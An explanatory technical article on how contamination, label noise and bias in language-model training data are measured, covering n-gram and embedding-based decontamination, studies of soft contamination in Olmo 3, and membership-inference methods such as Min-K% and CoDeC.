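# Measuring contamination, label noise and bias in training data, and linking them to model failures

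## Training data, its three defects and the failures they may cause

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it first on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text, then on much smaller sets of worked answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks that a program can grade. Nobody can read all of this data. Some of it repeats questions from tests later used to score the model, some of it is wrong, and some of it unintentionally favors one country, group or opinion. Researchers call these defects contamination, label noise and bias. They suspect that these defects cause several familiar failures: test scores that overstate what a model can do, wrong predictions, unwanted traits, and hallucination, which is the production of plausible false statements.

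### Probability and loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Training uses the same probabilities on text that already exists. The developers have the real next token, and they measure how much probability the model put on it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the real next word is "all", the loss is 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is 2.53, and a model certain of the right word would have a loss of zero. Over a text of *T* tokens the losses add up to

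$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position *t*. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise. An optimiser changes θ in small steps so that the loss falls. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. The loss depends only on which token came next in the document, so a false date and a correct one pull on the parameters in the same way.

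### The training stages and their labels

A label is the target that training pushes the model towards. In older machine learning it was typically a tag that a person attached to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam". Language models go through several stages of training, and each stage uses a different kind of label.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. It needs no human labels, because the label at each position is the next token in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is entirely public, which is why so much research on data defects relies on it. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the next step, called mid-training, used a further 100 billion selected tokens. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) trained on 15.1 trillion tokens before mid-training. About 10 trillion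 tokens of that project's pre-training data are synthetic, so a good share of the labels in a current corpus are machine-generated.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with worked answers. It uses the same loss, but only on the answer tokens. The answer is the label, and the model learns to imitate it, including any mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million such examples, and other language models wrote a large part of the answers.

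In preference training each example is a prompt *x* with two responses, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The label is the direction of the preference. The usual mathematical treatment, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every response has a score *r* and that the chance of a judge preferring $y^+$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

so that close scores mean near-random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such comparisons are not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may favour a response for its length or its confident tone. Often there is no annotator at all. For the 200,000 pairs behind Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model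 with 0.6 billion. That is a sensible bet on average, but wherever the small model happened to do better, the label points the wrong way.

In reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable, so the reward serves as the label. For mathematics, Olmo 3's grader compares the attempt with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of test cases, and for open-ended conversation, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Errors can therefore come from the reference answer, the test cases or the grader. For part of the coding data, the Olmo 3 team had a model write both a solution and the tests, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and removed the tests that the solution failed. This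 filter catches disagreements between the solution and the tests but would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

The order of the later stages varies. Olmo 3 follows the order given here, while the K2 Team first trained five specialised versions of their largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

### Memorisation and held-out tests

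A model can lower its loss on a passage by learning something general, such as grammar or how to add fractions, or by storing that particular passage, which is called memorisation. Memorisation is not always bad, since a model has to store facts somewhere. Models also don't memorise everything they are trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) treats a text's presence in the training data as a necessary but not sufficient condition for extracting it from a model.

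Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models on corpora into which they had inserted chosen texts. They found that memorisation depends largely on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the whole corpus. For example, a password that appears once is memorised better from a small corpus than from a large one. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training.

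A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, meant to distinguish general ability from memorisation. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part and ranking models on the test part. The test part is "held out", meaning the model has never trained on it, so a correct answer has to come from something more general than recall. This separation is hard to guarantee for language models, because developers gather their training data from the same web on which people publish, discuss and copy the tests. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that "true hold-out has never been tried".

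### One page with all three defects

Suppose a revision site for law students reprints a hundred questions from a legal benchmark, with answers. Two of the answers are wrong. All hundred questions concern the law of a single country, whose name does not appear on the page. A web crawler copies the page, and it ends up in a pre-training corpus.

The page is contaminated because it puts material from a test into the training data of a model that the test will later score. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, calls this "unintended train-test overlap". Contamination depends on the test as well as the document, so the same page would not contaminate the data of a developer who never uses that test. The copy need not be word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues define an exact duplicate as a training item that contains a test item verbatim, apart from formatting. They define a semantic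 duplicate as one that is worded differently but poses the same underlying problem, so that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Contamination by semantic duplicates is called soft contamination. In one of their examples, the test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains another function that does this with different names and a different method.

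The two wrong answers are label noise, meaning incorrect targets. The noise rate is the share of targets that are wrong, so it depends on what counts as a target. If a developer turns the page into a hundred fine-tuning examples, the rate is 2%. In pre-training, every token is a target, so two wrong letters in a multiple-choice key are a tiny fraction of the page.

The restriction to one country is the bias. A hidden bias is a systematic skew in the data that nobody intended or documented, and it can exist even when every sentence is true. The other 98 answers are correct where they apply, but a model trained on many pages like this one may still confidently tell a user abroad about a filing deadline that does not exist there. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he", which is unremarkable alone but teaches a model to link professors with men if the corpus repeats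 the pattern often enough. Detecting such a skew requires a standard for balanced coverage, and people can reasonably disagree about that standard. The benchmark does not reveal the bias because it covers the same country's law and therefore marks the narrow answers as correct.

Distinguishing the defects is useful because a repair for one can leave another in place or make it worse. Correcting the two wrong answers removes the noise but turns the page into a fully correct answer key for the benchmark. Paraphrasing the questions hides them from a search for exact copies, but the contamination remains in its soft form. Deleting the page removes both the contamination and the wrong answers but doesn't help readers in other countries, who need pages about their own law.

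The page's hundred questions may still have no visible effect on a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, particularly if the page occurs only once.

### Wrong labels in training and wrong labels in tests

"Label error" can refer to a wrong target in the training data, which changes the model, or to a wrong entry in a benchmark's answer key, which leaves the model unchanged but distorts the measurement of its performance.

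Benchmark errors can hide a model's failures or make correct answers look like failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argued that label errors can conceal real failures. After cleaning up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks, they found that leading models of the time still made mistakes on elementary-school word problems. More recent work on physics found mostly false failures. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 disputed cases from three benchmarks built on public sources. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. After the researchers dropped flawed questions and fixed the grading, the same models' average accuracy rose by 46 percentage points across nine pairings of model and benchmark, though part of that rise comes from scoring a smaller, cleaner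 set of questions.

Still, bad test labels can be a warning about training labels. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) argues that when more than a fifth of a test set is wrong, the likely cause is defective instructions rather than careless annotators, and that the training labels then probably have the same fault. The link is even closer with automatic graders, because the same kind of grader is used in both testing and training. Rule-based graders caused most of the errors on two of the physics benchmarks, and developers also use them to assign rewards in reinforcement learning. A grader that rejects a correct answer because of its notation takes one point off a model's test score, but during training it steers the model away from a correct answer.

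The law page shows how the two sorts of error can interact. If its two wrong answers come from the benchmark's own key, a model that has memorised the page gets full marks, and one that gives the legally correct answers loses two points. If the site's owner introduced the errors, a model that has memorised the page loses two points.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to link a defect in the data to a failure in the model, because finding both does not show that they are connected.

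One method is correlation across items. Researchers count how often each test question or fact occurs in the corpus and check whether the model does better or worse on the frequent ones. This can reveal a pattern over thousands of items in an existing large model, but it cannot rule out another cause. Wei and colleagues describe the standard difficulty, that a model may have memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple, and simple sentences tend to be repeated more often.

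Controlled insertion avoids this problem. Researchers add the defect on purpose, train a model, and compare it with one that had the same training without the defect. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) return to a saved state of a model, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of data and repeat that part of the training. They define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after such an edit. The edited property need not be the only cause, and the behaviour need not disappear. Wei and colleagues assigned test questions at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the corpus, so that simple and difficult questions were equally likely to be repeated. Such an experiment can show that a defect causes a failure at a given dose and model size, but not that it caused a failure observed in a different model, which may have been trained at a much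 larger scale. Wei and colleagues' largest Hubble models, for example, have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the number the K2 Team used to pre-train its largest model.

Attribution works backwards from a single output and estimates how much each training example changed it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the effect of removing a document *z* as

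$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

where *f* is some measure of the model's behaviour and $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters that training would have produced without *z*. Retraining once for every document is out of the question, so in practice researchers approximate, for instance with influence calculations. Attribution can point to candidate examples for one particular failure, but it cannot by itself establish that removing them would have prevented it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, reports that attribution scores and actual retraining can disagree. Matlin and colleagues recount a similar disappointment with a small language model: Coalson and colleagues ranked its training documents by their estimated contribution to toxic output, and dropping the top tenth reduced the toxicity by no more than 10%.

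## Searching a corpus for test material

Contamination is the easiest of the three defects to look for in a public corpus, because one can search for the text of the test itself. Developers decontaminate their private data by running the same kind of search before training and deleting the matches. Outsiders who cannot see the data have to rely on the model alone. One method is membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to judge whether it trained on a given text. Searching a corpus is still difficult, because a test question can appear in many forms and the usual tools find only some of them.

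### Degrees of contamination

If a training document contains a test question without its answer, the model can learn the wording and format but still has to work out the answer. If the document also contains the answer, the model can memorise the pair. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separated the two cases for Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the largest Llama 2 had an advantage of 7.3 points on questions the researchers found together with their answers, compared with 6.2 points across all kinds of match. Current pipelines make finer distinctions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes a check that separates leaked answers from leaked methods.

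Either kind of document can be an exact duplicate or a semantic one. Spiesberger and colleagues sort semantic duplicates into seven forms, including lightly altered copies, paraphrases, translations into another human or programming language, and different problems with the same algorithm. In one of their examples, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. The same short program solves both by keeping a running total and resetting it when it turns negative. Readers will disagree about whether this is contamination or a model learning to program.

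Finally, the corpus may contain other questions from the same source as the test. Many benchmarks come with a training set in the same style, often by the same writers. A model trained on that set still hasn't seen the test questions, but a good score is weaker evidence that it can solve problems in general. Ettinger and colleagues removed such questions from Olmo 3's mid-training data, including over 60,000 training examples from DROP, a benchmark of questions about passages, whereas *K2-Horizon* counted only matches with the test set for two of its benchmarks, ARC and GSM8K.

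### Matching runs of words

Nearly all decontamination relies on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure". Suppose a course website prints this task with one word added, "Write a function to flatten a given nested Python list structure", and copies the benchmark's solution below it. The steps below come from decon, an open tool that the Olmo 3 team wrote.

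The program first normalises the text, for instance by converting it to lower case, so that differences in formatting don't prevent a match. The protocol in *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper describing an open pre-training dataset, also removes very common words and standard exam instructions. Next, the program splits each test question into overlapping n-grams. With *n* = 5, the ten-word question gives six, starting with "write a function to flatten" and "a function to flatten a". The program stores these in an inverted index, a lookup table that lists the test items containing each n-gram.

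The program then reads through the corpus and looks up an n-gram at regular intervals. Nearly every lookup fails, but when one succeeds on the course page, such as "function to flatten a given", the program extends the match in both directions, one token at a time. It collects every other n-gram from the same question and stops looking for that question after 11 misses. It finds four of the six n-grams, because the extra word "Python" keeps the other two from matching.

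The score for the question is the weighted share of its n-grams that the program found:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

where $U_t$ is the set of distinct n-grams in the matched stretch of the training document and $U_e$ the set in the test question. The weight idf, or inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer n-grams. If all six weigh the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

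Next, decon combines the question and answer scores, normally giving the question a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25. A short question gets less weight because a short match is weaker evidence. For a question with six n-grams, decon multiplies the weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/20 = 0.65, which lowers it to about 0.49. If the answer gets the remaining 0.51 and the copied solution matches completely, the page scores 0.49 × 0.67 + 0.51 × 1, or about 0.84, before a further penalty for short texts.

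The last step is removal. *K2-Horizon* describes a modified version of decon that deletes every document scoring 0.85 or more, so the course page would stay in the corpus, including the solution. That pipeline also uses 8-grams for questions, and the added word breaks two of the three in the example question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) instead describes a procedure that cuts out up to 200 characters on each side of a match, splits the document there, and discards the whole document only after more than ten splits.

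The choice of *n* is a compromise, because shorter n-grams find more copies but also more coincidental matches. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4 in 2023. Thirteen remains the default maximum in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the manual for a widely used tool. A ten-word question contains no 13-gram, so a fixed 13-gram rule cannot find it unless the question appears with its answer or other text. Even 13-grams produce false matches. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists strings of answer options that appear in many quizzes, such as "a true true b false false c true false d false true". Microsoft's Phi-4 team kept a list of such phrases and tried not to remove them.

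These searches find few matches relative to the size of the corpora. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which it reports results. It lists 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and no dataset had more than 0.026% of its documents affected. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large collections of exam questions, account for 84.6% of the matches. *FLUX* (2026) reports only 243 overlapping documents among about 62 million and describes the remaining data as "contamination-free", which an n-gram search cannot establish. About 172,000 of the K2 matches scored 0.95 or higher, but a tool that finds near-exact copies would be expected to return such scores whatever else the corpus contains. The K2 team acknowledges that its search does not find paraphrased or translated items, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026)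 also names copies in other languages as a hard case for surface matching.

### Comparing scores on clean and matched questions

A match in the corpus does not show that the model gained anything from it. The easiest check is to compare the model's score on the questions without a match to its score on the whole test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, used this method. If the two scores are about the same, contamination probably had little effect, but if the model does worse on the questions without a match, the matches may have inflated the total.

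*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls the difference the estimated performance gain. When a share *d* of the questions has a match, it is

$$G = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}} = d\,(S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

so a large advantage on a few questions moves the total very little. For Llama 2, Meta found heavy overlap in 848 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, and the largest model scored 7.4 points higher on these than on the rest. That works out to about 0.6 points on the whole test.

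Meta also checked whether such gaps could be chance. In *Llama 2* (2023), the researchers formed four overlapping groups of questions according to how much of each question matched the training data, and computed for each group

$$Z_n = \frac{\bar{X} - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the group's average score, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation to expect for a random group of *n* questions. They accepted an effect only if *Z* was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups.

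Passing this test shows that the groups differ, but the cause may be that widely copied questions are easier. The result also depends on the cut-off for counting a question as matched. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that a cut-off of 20% of tokens may flag many questions that were not copied, while one of 80% may miss real copies. In the GPT-3 study, the search flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading tests, leaving hardly any clean ones for comparison. Such tests attach questions to passages that often come from reference works, so a passage can match even if its question is not in the corpus. For Llama 3, Meta chose the cut-off for each test that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to raise the estimate. Even so, it found virtually no effect on Natural Questions, a trivia test with 52% of its questions flagged.

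Training a model twice, with and without the matches, gives better evidence. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3's mid-training stage. Removing the matches substantially lowered scores on DROP, on the reading test SQuAD and on a set of mathematics problems. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate practice material, since they also removed the benchmarks' training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that had leaked completely, the model did better without the leaked data, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a translated corpus, using matches found in the English originals before translation, which found no consistent advantage either way.

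All these comparisons treat questions without an n-gram match as clean. Finding the reworded copies among them takes a different kind of search.

### Embedding search and model judges

An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

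which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two exercises about sorting lists may come out very close without being the same exercise, so a second step follows, in which a language model reads each promising pair and decides whether one really duplicates the other.

Developers have begun to use this method on the smaller datasets for fine-tuning. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* retrieves candidates with two simple similarity measures, one based on embeddings, and passes them to a judge. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the pairs it examined. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small models for robots and other devices, developers sent pairs with a similarity above 0.8 to a judge and then to human inspectors.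 The score differences after decontamination were mostly small.

A similarity cut-off of 0.8 may be too strict. Spiesberger and colleagues had a judge examine pairs across the whole range of scores. Almost none of the pairs below 0.35 were duplicates, while 60–85% of those above 0.8 were. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, so a good many duplicates lie in the middle. The exact numbers vary between embedding models.

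Retrieval saves money and also makes the judge's verdicts usable. Suppose a million training items include 400 duplicates of one test question, and the judge recognises 90% of duplicates but wrongly flags 5.5% of everything else, the upper limit that Spiesberger and colleagues measured for their judge. If it reads all million items, it flags 360 duplicates and about 55,000 other items, so only one flag in 154 is correct. Now suppose an embedding search first selects the closest 0.1%, or 1,000 items, and these include all 400 duplicates. The judge again flags 360 duplicates but only 33 of the 600 other items, so 92% of its flags are correct. To do as well without retrieval, it could wrongly flag no more than one item in 30,000. A real judge would make fewer mistakes on random web pages than on near misses, but its error rate would have to fall more than a thousandfold. The drawback is that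 retrieval misses any duplicate outside the closest 0.1%.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data in this way. They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training and mid-training data and all the data for the later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. For every question in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

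They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pre-training data and the first judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But false positives could inflate the figures, as a single one is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 500 candidates per question, an error rate of 5.5% would produce about 27 false positives, so the figures depend heavily on the second check. The combined error rate for CodeForces must have been much lower, since about a quarter of the problems had no duplicate flagged. The MBPP result is plausible because the benchmark includes tasks such as computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code is bound to contain.

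The definition of soft contamination matters more. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the training item was a different problem with the same algorithm. Close copies, paraphrases and translations together make up 27% and 30%, respectively. Someone who regards the rest as ordinary study material would still find soft contamination, but much less of it.

The researchers then ran existing filters over the pairs they had confirmed. The best single filter, GPT-4's 50-character rule, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. The GPT-3 rule removed 6.1% and Olmo 3's own pipeline 5.8%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures understate the filters' performance a little, because the Olmo team had already removed the easy cases from part of the corpus. They still confirm that n-gram counts such as those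 for K2-Horizon reveal very little about reworded material.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. For puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. Ettinger and colleagues had focused their n-gram search on mid-training, but a similar search of the reinforcement learning data should have found the puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% after supervised fine-tuning to 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase to the leaked puzzles. This is likely, but confirming it would require a matched run without those puzzles. They found no copies in the preference data, so the larger increase after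 preference training must have another cause.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, with worked answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. For each benchmark, they also used a control, a related test whose questions had not been duplicated. They use the term shallow generalisation for a gain on the unseen half but not on the control.

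| Accuracy (%) | Before | Exact copies, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Control, before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

*The semantic duplicates are the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.*

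The results differed across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, even when the duplicates told substantially altered stories. Fine-tuning on corpus texts that were close to MuSR in embedding space, but not duplicates, hardly changed accuracy, so a similar topic was not enough to improve it. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped but paraphrases hardly did, and puzzles that the researchers had shuffled, moved to new categories and paraphrased lowered accuracy to about 28%. ZebraLogic was a poor subject, though, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of it. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the seen questions, while semantic duplicates helped both halves. They also raised the score on the control, a coding test called HumanEval, by almost 12 points, so the effect was not shallow by the researchers' definition. The model may have become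 better at programming, although each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

MuSR is therefore the main evidence for shallow generalisation, but its control is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%, so the test might not have shown a real improvement in reasoning. The worked answers also contributed. In a shorter run with a weaker model as the teacher, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 86–87%.

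These experiments trained models only on duplicates, which no developer would do. To choose a more realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues used the finding that 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were true duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test question. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than a model trained on the ordinary examples alone. For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the differences were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

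The Qwen results are more reliable than the Olmo results. After five passes the two Olmo models were level on the unseen questions, and a gap then opened partly because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. If its score had not fallen, the gap would have been 5 points. The duplication rate is also less realistic than it sounds. It comes from simple coding exercises, whereas the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, so one benchmark made up 5% of the training examples. The rate was extrapolated from a sample of matches, and an appendix to the same paper describes only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP question among roughly 350 million texts, a far smaller share.

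The MuSR experiment nevertheless shows that comparing clean and matched questions can greatly underestimate the effect of contamination. After fine-tuning on exact copies of some test questions, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the copied questions and 87.3% on the rest. The comparison would have estimated a gain of 0.3 points on the whole test, but training on the copies had raised the score by more than 20 points.

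## Detecting contamination from the model alone

In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data. Without that data, outsiders have to judge contamination from the text a model generates and, where the developer allows it, from the probabilities the model assigns to text they supply. All the methods assume that a model responds differently to text it was trained on, but they make different assumptions about how the response differs.

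### Low loss and Min-K%

The simplest form of membership inference computes the model's loss on a passage and classifies the passage as seen in training if the loss is below a threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the passage is, so an unseen sentence full of stock phrases can easily have a lower loss than a seen one full of rare names.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the most surprising tokens. They assumed that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, and that training on the text would have raised the probability of those words. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

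$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x_i \in E} \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *E* is the set of the *k*% of tokens in *x* with the lowest probabilities. They used *k* = 20, so in a ten-token sentence only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gives these probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.26. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41, and the sentence looks more like training data.

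"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" tests the Min-K% score on WikiMIA, a set of 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older pages, which they probably had. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. Detection was easier for larger models and longer passages, so contamination is harder to detect in benchmarks made of one-sentence questions.

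Min-K% doesn't fully solve the problem of predictable text. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method tends to flag unseen passages made of common words. A successor, Min-K%++, corrects for this by normalising each token's probability, but needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which closed models often don't provide.

### The published order of a benchmark

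*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses a different sign of contamination, the order of a benchmark's questions. In most benchmark files, this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file may teach the model which question follows which, making the published order more probable.

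The basic test computes the log probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* random orders. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the p-value is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01 if the published order beats all of them, and 0.05 if four shuffles beat it. It can't fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. Reaching 0.00001 would take 99,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the entire file again for each one.

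Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs less computation. They cut the file into about 50 shards of neighbouring questions. For each shard, they subtract the average log probability of shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average across the shards. The published order only has to be more probable than the average shuffle in most shards, rather than more probable than nearly every shuffle.

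Oren and colleagues tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20.2 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The sharded test found all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, the detection threshold was around four copies. On open models of the time, the only low p-value for a single-file benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. They warn that this is borderline significant, given 35 such combinations of model and benchmark.

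The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of examples in the file is arbitrary. Numbered questions or adjacent duplicates break it. The researchers had to drop 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them in models that could not have seen the benchmark. The test also works only if the training data preserves the file's order. A revision site that reprints a hundred benchmark questions, sorted by topic, would contaminate a model without the test detecting it.

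### Examples that stop helping

A few examples from a benchmark usually make the next question easier for a model to predict, because they reveal its format and vocabulary. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, assume that this help disappears, or turns into harm, if the model has trained on the benchmark. It then knows the style already, and the extra text may disrupt its recall of the memorised question. Their method, CoDeC, computes the average log probability of each item *x* on its own, then again with another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it. If Δ(*x*) is the second value minus the first, the contamination score of a dataset with *N* items is

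$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

or simply the share of items that became less probable. If 850 out of 1,000 questions do, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, particularly when their items are so varied that one example tells the model nothing about the next. They therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

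On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss. These figures are for whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the WikiMIA results for single passages. About a hundred items were enough for a stable score.

CoDeC responds to related text as well as to the benchmark. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen, and training on cropped or otherwise altered versions raised the score on the originals. CoDeC is therefore one of the few methods that might detect semantic duplicates. But Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. A model trained only on a benchmark's official practice set could get the same score.

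### Shuffled options and altered tests

Some checks need only the model's answers. One is to reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. A model that has memorised "C" as the answer to a question will get it wrong when the correct option moves to A, while a model that works out the answer should still get it right. The check misses models that have memorised the wording of the correct option, and it can wrongly flag models that favour certain letters.

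A more demanding check is to write new questions in the style of the benchmark, or to alter the old ones so that a memorized answer is no longer correct. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) alters DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks and updating the grading tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks on two recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

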